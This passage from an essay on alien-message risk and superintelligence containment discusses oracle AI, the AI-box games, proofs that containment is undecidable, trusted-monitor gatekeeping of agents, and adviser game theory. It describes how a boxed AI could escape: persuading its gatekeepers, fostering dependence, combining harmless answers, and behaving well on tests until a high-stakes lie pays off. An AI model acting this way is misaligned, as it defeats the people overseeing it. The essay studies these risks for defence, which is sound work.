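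Their story suggests that the chance might rise, since every trade gives the AI more computing capacity and every year gives it more practice with its guards. But the guards can also repair flaws or end the experiment. If the risk were a steady 1% a year, a government that ended the experiment after one year would have run a 1% risk, though it could not undo whatever people had already built on the AI's advice. Hippke and Learned include bombs for ending the experiment but assume that nobody uses them. Their argument works against running such an AI indefinitely, but much less well against a short experiment.

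Although they argue that the prison always fails, they still strongly encourage people to read an incoming message, because they believe that the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. This makes sense if they think that most senders are friendly, and they do suggest that the chance of meeting a malicious civilisation first might be very low. But the safety of reading then depends on the same guess about the aliens' motives that Sagan made.

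### What a distant sender cannot know

Shostak (2018), in *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, replied that an alien virus would have a compatibility problem. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, worked because its makers designed it to attack Windows. Aliens more than 40 light years away cannot yet know that we have personal computers, and those more than 80 light years away cannot know that we have computers at all.

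Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, could have made these distances shorter, because they allow for the time signals from Earth take to reach the aliens but not for the time the message takes to travel back. A message arriving today from 40 light years away left 40 years ago, when the newest signals the aliens had received from Earth were already 40 years old, so it would be based on the Earth of 80 years ago. To design a message for personal computers, the aliens would have to live within about 20 light years.

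Leech replied to Carrigan that a one-way message gives the attacker no feedback. Human attackers study a program before they attack it, or at least try things and see how it responds. Without a response, an attacker has to get everything right at once. A thief opening a combination lock with eight dials of ten digits needs at most 80 tries if each dial clicks at the correct digit, but may need 100 million if the dials are silent. A thief in another solar system wouldn't even find out that the lock had opened. Even with assumptions that favoured the aliens, Leech estimated that they would have to transmit for some 80 million years to cover every way of breaking into the astronomers' software, not counting any program to act once inside.

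The same objection applies to *Pluribus*. As Cooper notes, viruses that infect people are closely adapted to human biology, and the planet in the series is 600 light years away. Its inhabitants' latest view of Earth would have been 1,200 years out of date by the time their message arrived. Hoyle's plot is more plausible in this respect, because the computer first makes a crude creature and produces a human being only after it has studied people.

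The objection is much weaker against Hippke and Learned's library. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out in 2006 that a message could describe a computer and include code to run on it. The receivers would build or simulate that computer, so the aliens would not need to know anything about ours. They would still have to teach strangers how the machine works without being able to answer questions. Shostak doubts that they could. He compares us to the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi faced with a digital television signal, and Lem's scientists are in the same position throughout.

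Shostak also says that radio searches average what they receive over seconds or minutes, which would turn any message into "digital goo". In the 2003 article, Shostak granted that this is less true of searches for laser flashes. But the averaging protects people only during the search. Once astronomers had found an artificial signal, they would want to read the message and would use or build a receiver that could record it.

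### The rules in 2026

Michael Garrett, the astronomer who chairs the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, considers the concern legitimate. He told Cooper in January 2026 that much depends on whether a signal carries information, since a plain tone has no content that could harm anyone. People might be able to quarantine a download from outside networks, but Garrett thought there would probably always be some risk of a connection if the sender were very advanced. He also thought the download might benefit us if it were a language model that gave us great insight into the aliens' world.

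Since 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, has had a voluntary declaration on how to handle a detection. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes the long consultation that led to the latest revision. The SETI committee approved the new text in a vote that ended in January 2026 (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2026, *A new version of the SETI protocols*), and the Academy's trustees then adopted it. The Academy's new *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 1 June and replaces the 2010 version.

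Under the new Declaration, astronomers who confirm a signal should promptly inform the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General. Their report should include any information found in the signal, and they should store the data in at least two places where other scientists can use it. This is close to the opposite of quarantine. The Declaration does call for "precautionary protocols", but it doesn't define them and mentions them as a way to protect the evidence rather than the people who read it. No clause deals with decontamination or with running code from a message.

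There is a good case for sharing the message openly. Cooper's greatest fear is that governments would hoard or fight over what they received, and anyone with a suitable telescope could receive a repeating signal anyway. But sharing also increases the number of people who might run the code. If 100 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of releasing something harmful, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%, by the same calculation as for a century in the lunar prison. The cautious laboratories could not lower this figure much by taking more care, because the risk would come from the careless ones.

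The Declaration is stricter about replies. Astronomers should send none before international consultations through the United Nations and similar bodies. A press release from the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) describes this as a decision for all of humanity. The rule denies feedback to the distant sender, who would have had to wait years for it anyway. It does not mention conversation with a machine built from the message, which could use people's answers immediately. The Academy still plans to write best-practice guidelines and set up a permanent sub-committee on what to do after a detection, and either could address this omission.

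### Curiosity in place of feedback

A sender that cannot hear its receivers has to rely on their curiosity. The receivers must record the message, decode it, build or run what it describes, and then act on the results, and they can stop at any step. The sender can't reassure them if they get nervous, or make another offer if the first doesn't interest them. It has to choose a lure in advance that would appeal to strangers, such as the design for limitless fuel that the aliens in the film *Species* (1995) send before their more dangerous instructions.

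A sender can partly make up for this by reaching many civilisations. If half of all receivers continued at each of five steps, only one in 32 would finish, so a message to a single planet would probably fail. But a broadcast that reached 1,000 civilisations would succeed with about 31 of them, and the sender would not need to know which. If those 31 then passed the message on, as the hive mind in *Pluribus* intends to, messages that receivers had found hard to resist would make up a growing share of those in circulation. Hippke and Learned remark that sending a harmful message is cheaper than sending battleships, and the low cost would make so many failures acceptable.

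The receivers' main protection is therefore the sender's ignorance of them, and they lose it if they run a program that can observe and answer them. A government could keep this protection by reading the pictures and plain text but refusing to run any code or build anything it could not explain. Hippke and Learned recommend much the same restraint for our own broadcasts, which they think should contain simple text, images and music but no code. A government that followed this rule would have to turn down the galactic library, even if it came from friends.

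## A superintelligence that may only answer questions

The AI in Hippke and Learned's lunar prison is a kind of oracle because it can only talk to its captors. AI safety researchers have mainly studied oracles that people design. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, covers the arguments on both sides.

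### The case for and against

The main attraction of an oracle is that it has fewer ways to escape. An AI with access to a factory could get out in ways its designers never thought of, whereas an oracle in a bunker has to work through the people who read its answers. The companion paper recommends crude barriers because an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced electronic lock with a blinking light but, without limbs, couldn't break down a wall.

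People might also find it easier to agree on an oracle. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to hold their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This agreement is limited, because the owners could still use accurate answers for selfish or destructive ends, as the companion paper grants, and a question such as "How should we reform pensions?" has no accurate answer until someone decides what the reform is for.

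The first objection to relying on a question-only limit is that the oracle could still persuade people. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* compares the oracle to a committee of extremely smart and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. Such an oracle could research every reply without a noticeable delay, offer an altruist a world free of disease, and exploit rivalries within the institution guarding it. It might also supply a brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw.

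Dependence is another risk, even if the oracle never deceives anyone. The oracle might become so important to the economy that people would not dare turn it off, whatever it did. Every correct answer makes this more likely, because the staff who used to do the work leave or forget how. An institution could practise working without its oracle, but its decisions would be worse on those days.

The companion paper suggests several precautions that operators could combine. They could wipe the oracle's memory after each run, which would prevent some long-term plans. They could put the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie would work only if every oracle told it. They could also check a random sample of answers, chosen only after the oracle has answered, so that it can't behave well only on the answers that will be checked.

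According to the companion paper, a thousand such checks should give a pretty good estimate of the oracle's trustworthiness. That is true if the faults are common, but if one answer in 10,000 is a trap, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no traps about 90% of the time. The operators also can't check answers that people couldn't have worked out themselves, given enough time, and those answers are the main reason for building a superintelligence.

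### The confinement games

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote "That Alien Message", began playing a game in which one person pretends to be an AI in a box and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to let it out. The two talk by text for at least two hours. Afterwards, they may reveal only the result unless both agree to share more.

The first two games had no other agreed rules. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set and reported that he had followed the AI player's rules in both games. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player may not offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out.

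Yudkowsky played the AI each time, promising to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the AI stayed in the box. Both gatekeepers let it out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky reported three more games, played after people began offering thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if Yudkowsky could persuade them to let the AI out. Yudkowsky won the first and lost the other two, for a total of three wins in five games.

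If the players reported the results truthfully, some people who were confident of refusing changed their minds after a text conversation with another human, which refutes the claim that nobody would. The results do not show how often this would happen, and Yudkowsky describes them as "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of the population, three releases in five games would be consistent with a true rate of about 15% to 95%.

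Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that sceptics could not read them and claim they would have held out. As a result, outsiders also can't learn which arguments worked, or whether they worked only because it was a game. The gatekeepers risked only a few dollars by releasing an imaginary AI, whereas releasing a real one might endanger everyone. Yudkowsky's two defeats are equally weak evidence of safety, because a superintelligence might succeed where a human failed.

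The rules also exclude most of an institution's defences. The gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. Yudkowsky proposed versions with a committee of gatekeepers but left others to try them. Because the AI player could type anything, the games provide no evidence about an oracle that can only answer yes or no.

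### Paying only for answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would get it released, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. They do not try to estimate how persuasive it would be. Under their assumptions, an ordinary oracle would always give an answer that gets it released. They propose two designs that they argue would still be safe.

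The first is the counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the question is what a company's share price will be in three months. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero as soon as it has answered, and only then read the answer. But in a small, randomly chosen share of cases, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits three months and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The reward is

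R = I_E S(F, o)

Here E is the event that the machine hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. The indicator I_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise. F is the quantity the oracle is asked to predict, here the future share price, and o is the oracle's output. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest expected score to an oracle that reports its true expectation of F.

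One such rule is −(F − o)², or minus the square of the error. If the oracle thinks that the price will be 4 with probability 1/4 and 8 with probability 3/4, its expectation is 7. By reporting 7, it can expect a score of

−(1/4 × 3² + 3/4 × 1²) = −3

By reporting 6 or 8, it can expect only −4.

A manipulative answer gains the oracle nothing under this design. If people read it, the reward is zero, even if they then release the oracle. If nobody reads it, it cannot manipulate anyone, and it will probably score badly as a forecast. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the value of F it expects if nobody reads the answer. Because the design removes the motive for manipulation, the operators do not need to keep the answers short, and they can ask many questions at once and add up the scores.

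The design works only if the automatic scoring system is impossible to manipulate and has something to measure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, for example, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody has read the forecast. The operators must also accept the loss of an erased answer. If they instead asked a second oracle the same question and read its answer, the first oracle might anticipate this and forecast a world that the second had influenced.

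Armstrong and O'Rourke also model the oracle as an agent that tries to maximise this reward. Training might give a real system a different aim, in which case their argument would give no assurance about its answers.

### Forecasts that change the facts

Some purposes call for a forecast that ignores its own influence. To decide whether to issue a warning, a flood agency wants to know how many people would drown without one. An investor, however, wants to know what a company will actually earn, and a published forecast may change that.

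Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies, whose profits without a forecast would be 25, 24 and so on down to 0. Publishing a forecast influences investors and customers, so a company's actual profit becomes

0.7x + 0.6p

where x is its profit without a forecast and p is the forecast. They trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle. For a company due to make 6, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw, but not for published ones. More training would not have helped, because the network got feedback only on forecasts that nobody saw.

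A published forecast p comes true if p = 0.7x + 0.6p, which gives p = 1.75x, or 10.5 for this company. Forecasters could reach this figure without understanding why. If they published 6 and saw a profit of 7.8, they might publish 7.8 next time and see 8.88, then publish 8.88 and see about 9.53. As long as x stayed at 6, the gap between the profit and 10.5 would shrink by 40% each time.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study this process in general in *Performative Prediction*. They call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they aim to predict. A model is performatively stable if its predictions are calibrated to the outcomes that follow when people act on them. They identify conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable model. In the company example, retraining leads to a stable model because raising the forecast by one unit raises the profit by only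 0.6. If it raised the profit by 1.2, the forecasts and profits would keep climbing.

A forecaster can reach such a point without anyone intending it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn as data arrive converges to performative stability. An institution that keeps retraining its forecaster may therefore get forecasts that come true partly because people believe them.

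A good record of accuracy is then weak evidence that the forecasts are useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable models converge on the one with the highest expected loss. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes a method that slows retraining to prevent large jumps between versions of a model. This can help the forecasts stabilize, but it does not ensure that the stable forecasts are good.

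An oracle that understands its own influence may also have an incentive to forecast dishonestly. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) call a forecast honest if it matches what the oracle believes after taking the forecast's effect into account. They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes rewards a dishonest forecast more than an honest one, even when exactly one honest forecast exists.

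This can happen with forecasts of a bank run. Suppose that if the oracle publishes a probability p of a run, the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The only honest forecast is 50%, where the published and true probabilities match. The operators give the oracle a better score for a smaller squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0.

| Published chance of a run | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
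|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The oracle earns the most reward by announcing either that a run is impossible or that it is certain, and both announcements earn the same amount. It could therefore influence whether the bank is likely to survive and still earn the most reward.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that make this kind of dishonesty as small as the operators like. But if several forecasts would each come true once published, an honest oracle could still publish any of them. A counterfactual oracle has no such choice, because its reward depends only on what happens when nobody has seen the forecast.

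### A short list of approved answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose its answer from a short list its operators believe is safe. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or the names of companies on a stock exchange. The operators could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow anything shorter. People read every answer this oracle gives, so its reward may depend on events that the answer has influenced.

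For example, an investment fund could ask which of n companies' shares will do best over the next week. If the oracle's choice finishes in position r, its reward is

(n − r) / (n − 1)

which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. But if investors rush to buy the shares that the oracle names, it may be choosing the winner instead of predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which announcing the answer does not change which answer is best.

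The question can be quite vague. For example, a foundation looking for a promising research project could fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The foundation would not need to define "better" in advance.

The oracle's reward for each answer must not depend on what happens after later questions. If it does, the oracle may earn more in total by giving a slightly worse answer now to prepare for a later one. A series of individually harmless answers might then together lead to its release. An oracle that maximizes only the reward for its current answer has no reason to do this.

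Two oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the operators trust any five-bit message, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half is one of 32 messages they consider safe, but together the halves form one of 1,024 ten-bit messages, which the operators have not checked. Similarly, bleach and ammonia may each be safe to use, but mixing them produces poisonous gas.

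The first oracle has nothing to gain from a dangerous combination if the operators can check its half of the answer, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles are still waiting for their rewards when people read it, and both would benefit if the combined message got them released.

Thirty yes-or-no answers are enough to select one of 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, courses of action. A ministry planning a power station might ask whether to build on the coast, then whether to use a private contractor, and let each answer determine the next question. At one question a day, the ministry would have a complete plan in a month, but reviewing every possible plan beforehand, at one a second, would take 34 years.

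An oracle needs fewer answers to convey the same amount of information when it has more possible answers to choose from. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* discusses an oracle that can answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and 19 such answers can distinguish between more than a billion possibilities. If the oracle can give a percentage to one decimal place, three answers are enough.

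These numbers measure how much an oracle could influence, but they don't establish that it controls the ministry. If officials can tell a good answer from a bad one at every step, they have only had help with thirty decisions. The danger is greater if officials can judge the answers only as a set and the oracle has its own aims. Wiping the oracle's memory between questions may not remove this danger, because a detailed twentieth question can reveal most of the previous nineteen answers. Even a single answer may matter a lot if it is a recommendation, since the oracle can use all of its superior ability to choose what to recommend.

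### Can anyone prove that the box will hold?

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They imagine a perfect checker that can always determine, in finite time, whether running any given program on a given input would harm humans. The operators would run only the programs that passed.

The proof that no such checker can exist starts with an arbitrary program T and builds a second program around it. The second program runs T in isolation, then does something harmful, so it causes harm if and only if T eventually stops. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any program stops by examining the second program built around it. But Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can determine this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

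A checker may have to solve an open mathematical problem to decide whether a program is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Running the program for a million steps revealed nothing wrong, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026.

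To apply the theorem, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve every case of the containment problem. They accept that an approximate method might make the error rate arbitrarily small, but not zero.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to check particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also write programs that are easier to check, and could design a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Yampolskiy, who is pessimistic about confinement, also notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof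 works "only for arbitrary programs".

This reply is correct about the theorem, but it does not show that anyone can check a real superintelligence. CSER acknowledges that complex programs may still have consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues mentioned about 40 very simple computing machines, with only five internal states each, that nobody had proved would run forever. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The longest run that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. People can therefore solve particular cases of an undecidable problem, but this was the first new result of its kind in over 40 years, and the machines were tiny compared with any AI.

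Much depends on who writes the program. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs that the methods could classify, every unsafe one performed the forbidden action within 128 steps, so a short test was enough to catch it.

Pérez-Acle then tested programs designed to defeat particular checkers. Each program got the checker's verdict on itself and did the opposite. Only the checker that ran the program for the whole time allowed was always right. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This is reassuring about ordinary software, but much less so about a program written by a capable AI that wants it to pass.

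The operators don't have to be able to judge every program, because they can accept only the kinds they know how to check and reject the rest, including many that are safe. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system that accepts extensions to an operating system only if it can prove them safe. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends building guarantees into an AI's architecture, including a guarantee that it will always stop, instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards.

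The disagreement is about how much operators would give up by running only AIs they can verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that an AI could be safe even if its safety could not be proved within the chosen formal framework. A strict gatekeeper would have to reject such an AI. Alfonseca and colleagues think that problems such as epidemics and climate change require powerful sensors and unrestricted programming languages, so programs simple enough to verify could not help with them. CSER thinks that a system could exceed human abilities without being able to run arbitrary programs. Neither side has proved its point, because the theorem does not determine how useful a verifiable AI could be.

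A low-bandwidth oracle avoids part of this problem. If its hardware can print only "yes" or "no" and cuts the program off after an hour, the operators know every possible output without analysing the program. If nothing leaks out of the box another way, they only need to consider what people might do after reading a yes, a no or nothing. They cannot use computability theory to answer that question, and it becomes harder as the answers accumulate.

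### The agents of 2026

Many AI agents in 2026 do much more than answer questions. Pérez-Acle describes language models that submit code to read data, call other software or carry out a sequence of actions. If a computer runs that code automatically, the model's answer takes effect as an action, and a person may never read it. An agent with internet access does not need to persuade a gatekeeper to connect it. A chatbot that only talks to people is closer to an oracle, but it can send them thousands of words, and they may copy its code straight into a computer.

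The counterfactual design is difficult to apply to these agents because, although operators can hide a forecast from everyone, they cannot hide a payment or a deleted file from the people it affects. They could let the agent act in an isolated copy of the system, but an agent that recognised the copy might behave differently there.

Approved lists are easier to adapt, because operators can restrict an agent to certain commands. Operators then face the problem of the two oracles on a larger scale. Reading a customer's file and sending an email may both be routine, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the file. With a list of 32 commands, an agent that issues ten in a row has about 10^15 possible sequences. Operators cannot review them all in advance, so they have to watch what the agent does. Some use a trusted model as the gatekeeper, which examines an untrusted model's code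 before it runs.

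## An adviser whose claims cannot be checked

A low-bandwidth oracle has few possible answers because its operators wrote a short list. An adviser's useful vocabulary can also shrink without anyone limiting it, if the receiver knows that the adviser has a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how far it shrinks in a model of what economists now call cheap talk, meaning free, nonbinding messages that cannot be checked. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum* (2021) repaired the proof of the 1982 paper's main theorem, though the theorem itself was correct.

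### Why only rough claims survive

Suppose a council has to decide what share of a fund to spend on flood defences. The right share, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1, and the council considers every value equally likely. Its engineer knows θ but would always like to spend a little more, θ + b, where b is the engineer's bias. If the council spends a, the two sides lose

council: (a − θ)²

engineer: (a − θ − b)²

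Both sides know b, but the council cannot check anything the engineer says about θ.

Suppose the right share is 0.40 and b is 0.05, so the engineer wants 0.45. If the council took reports at face value, the engineer would report 0.45 and get it. If the council learned to subtract 0.05, the engineer would report 0.50 and still get 0.45. The engineer can always add back whatever the council subtracts, so the council can't rely on an exact figure, even though the two sides want nearly the same thing.

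Rough reports can be honest because they make small exaggerations impossible. Suppose the engineer says only "low", "middle" or "high", and the council spends the midpoint of the range that word stands for. Exaggerating would raise spending to at least the midpoint of the next range, which may be more than the engineer wants.

For this to work, an engineer whose θ lies exactly on the cut between two ranges must be indifferent between the two words. Let a cut at t separate a range of length L below it from a range of length M above it. The midpoints are t − L/2 and t + M/2, and the engineer's preferred share, t + b, must lie halfway between them:

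t + b = t + (M − L)/4

This gives M = L + 4b, so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest range has length L1, then N ranges fill the interval from 0 to 1 when

N × L1 + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

L1 has to be above zero, so N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

With b at 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. The cuts fall at 0.133 and 0.467, and the council spends 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733, depending on which range the engineer reports. An engineer who knows that the right share is 0.40 would like 0.45. Saying "middle" gets 0.3, which is closer to 0.45 than the 0.733 that "high" gets, so the engineer truthfully says "middle". The highest range is the widest, so "high" conveys the least, because the engineer would like to claim that a lot of money is necessary anyway.

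A choice among three words carries at most 1.58 bits. The council's mean squared error is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it had no advice and always spent half the fund. Its typical error therefore falls from about 29 percentage points to 13.

| Engineer's bias | Most ranges possible | Most bits | Council's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 4.46 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.81 | 0.003 |
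| 0.05 | 3 | 1.58 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 1 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.083 |

These are the best equilibria. The two sides could also settle on fewer ranges, or on none, as when the licensing office ignores every flag.

Distrust can therefore limit communication more tightly than bandwidth does. An honest engineer who could send only two yes-or-no answers would divide the interval into four equal ranges and leave the council with an error of 0.005. The engineer with a bias of 0.05 leaves it with three times that error, even in a report of unlimited length.

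This also hurts the engineer, whose expected loss is the council's error plus b², or about 0.018. If the council could believe exact reports, that loss would fall to 0.0025. The engineer would gain from committing in advance to a reporting rule, if that were possible, and the council might also learn more by consulting a rival.

### Asking which instead of how much

At a bias of 0.25, the council can learn nothing about how much to spend, but it may still learn something by asking a different question. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from an MIT game theory course, gives an example from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods and wants to sell one, no matter which. The value to the buyer of each good, and of keeping the money, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller would praise either good, so the buyer can't trust praise, but the seller has no reason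 to lie about which good is better. If the seller names the better one, its expected value rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and so does the chance of a sale.

The council could use the same method by asking the engineer to rank two flood schemes of equal cost. This works only if the engineer doesn't care which scheme wins. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because even a slight preference between the goods might determine what the seller says. A small commission on one good could create such a preference.

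### Lost letters and interrupted conversations

In Crawford and Sobel's best equilibria, every message arrives as sent. Blume, Board and Kawamura showed in *Noisy talk* (2007) that an unreliable channel can be better for both sides. They credit the idea to the game theorist Roger Myerson, whose example used a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time.

The engineer with a bias of 0.25 can convey nothing about the right share over a reliable channel, but can convey something if the post loses one letter in ten, the best rate for this bias under Blume and colleagues' formula. The engineer writes a letter only if the right share is above 1/6. If no letter arrives, the council doesn't know whether the engineer kept silent or the post lost the letter, so it spends 0.25. If a letter arrives, it spends 0.583. When the right share is exactly 1/6, the engineer wants 0.417, halfway between the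 two, so the engineer prefers silence below 1/6 and a letter above it. Losing some letters reduces the council's error from 0.083 to 0.0625.

Lost messages help because the council can't be sure that a silence is deliberate. Over a reliable channel, the council would take silence to mean that the right share was very low, and it would spend less than the engineer could accept. When the silence might be an accident, the council spends more, which is what the engineer wants.

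The gain from noise is much smaller when the adviser's and council's interests are closer. With a bias of 0.1, an error rate of one message in 126 allows three ranges instead of two, and the council's error falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The finer ranges alone would have reduced it to 0.0280, but the message errors and the council's uncertainty about them cancel most of that improvement. At a few exact values of the bias, such as 0.125, noise does not help. An intermediary can sometimes improve communication as noise does. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister can learn more from a junior official when a senior official with the opposite bias filters the reports.

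Krishna and Morgan (2004) found that several rounds of conversation can help too. In the example Wolitzky works through, the bias is again 0.1, and the engineer first says whether the right share is above or below 0.2. They then draw lots, and the conversation continues with probability 5/9. If it continues, an engineer who said "above" also says whether the share is above or below 0.4. If it ends there, the council knows only that the share is above 0.2, and it spends 0.6.

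An engineer who knows that the right share is exactly 0.2 wants 0.3. Saying "below" gets the engineer 0.1, a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" gets exactly 0.3 if the conversation continues, but 0.6 if it breaks off, a loss of 0.09. The conversation breaks off with probability 4/9, so the expected loss from saying "above" is also 0.04. Engineers with lower figures admit them at the start because they risk an interruption if they don't. The council's error is again 0.0300, and no neutral go-between could reduce it.

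Neither side must be able to control the random draw that decides whether the conversation continues. Each side can name a number from 0 to 8 at the same moment, and the conversation continues if the sum leaves a remainder of 0 to 4 when divided by 9. If one side picks at random, the other cannot change the 5-in-9 chance of continuing.

A far more capable sender could defeat both arrangements by removing their randomness. It could send ten copies of the letter, or learn which numbers the officials tend to pick. The council would need dice, and a postal service the sender could not monitor or influence.

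### Telling the truth until it matters

So far the council has known the engineer's bias. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and only behaviour can demonstrate reliability. The other party can therefore benefit from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information, and Sobel also describes when it benefits from exploiting that reputation.

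For example, suppose an adviser will answer eleven minor questions and then one major one. A hostile adviser gains 1 from a successful lie about a minor question and 100 from a successful lie about the major one. The council discovers every lie soon afterwards and dismisses the liar. A hostile adviser therefore answers the first eleven questions truthfully, as an honest adviser would. If the council initially thought there was a 10% chance that the adviser was hostile, then by Bayes' rule its estimate should still be 10% after eleven truthful answers.

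The record would be better evidence if hostile advisers were likely to lie about minor questions. If they lied about half of them, five true answers would reduce the council's suspicion from 10% to about 0.3%. But a patient adviser may answer minor questions truthfully while it waits for one worth lying about, so a long trial on harmless tasks may reveal very little about it. A more capable adviser is also more likely to recognise which question is worth waiting for.

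The council has still received eleven true answers from an enemy. Sobel's theory offers a fairly good justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts, as long as the adviser always has more to gain by waiting. An institution could try to avoid any decision that is far more important than the rest, or hide which decisions are important. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a proposal by Chen and colleagues to give an AI many tasks without revealing which are tests. If the AI has imperfect recall and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI either eventually misbehaves on one or behaves well to avoid detection. An AI that could tell tests from real tasks would defeat the scheme.

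### When the council is wrong about the bias

Suppose the council believes that the engineer's bias is 0.05 and responds to the three words accordingly, but the engineer actually wants to spend as much as possible. The engineer then always says "high", so the council always spends 0.733. The council's error is 0.138, which is worse than with no advice.

A hostile adviser could do much more damage with the same three words. By saying "high" whenever the right share is below 0.4 and "low" whenever it is above, the adviser can raise the council's error to 0.378, four and a half times the error with no advice. The error would be even larger, 0.583, if the council accepted exact figures at face value, so limiting the adviser to three words offers some protection, though much less than ignoring the adviser would.

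An institution that is unsure of its adviser's bias can give more weight to claims that go against the adviser's apparent interest. Blume and colleagues cite a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the adviser may or may not be biased upwards, and an unbiased adviser can report sufficiently low values exactly. A shareholder might likewise give more weight to a broker's advice to sell. This approach doesn't help against a hostile adviser, who would understate a need if that did more damage.

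Checking the advice against known facts may not reveal hostility either. Fudenberg and Liang consider a risky treatment that helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. An AI receives an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports what share of each group needs treatment. In the worst case, everyone who needs treatment is in the smaller group, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with the known total. The doctors then treat everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it.

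As a defence, Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI can affect. Suppose only 25% of patients need treatment, and the AI receives only an attribute that separates 1% of patients from the other 99%. The AI can then cause wrongful treatment for at most 1% of patients, because the known total rules out any claim that most of the larger group need treatment. If half of all patients need treatment, that claim becomes possible, and a lie could lead the doctors to treat the 99%.

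This kind of limit is more useful than counting bits because it restricts what a lie can do even if nobody knows the AI's motives. But it also means an honest AI could help only a few patients. And it relies on the doctors' statistics being correct, so those statistics should not come from the AI.

### A forty-page argument for "high"

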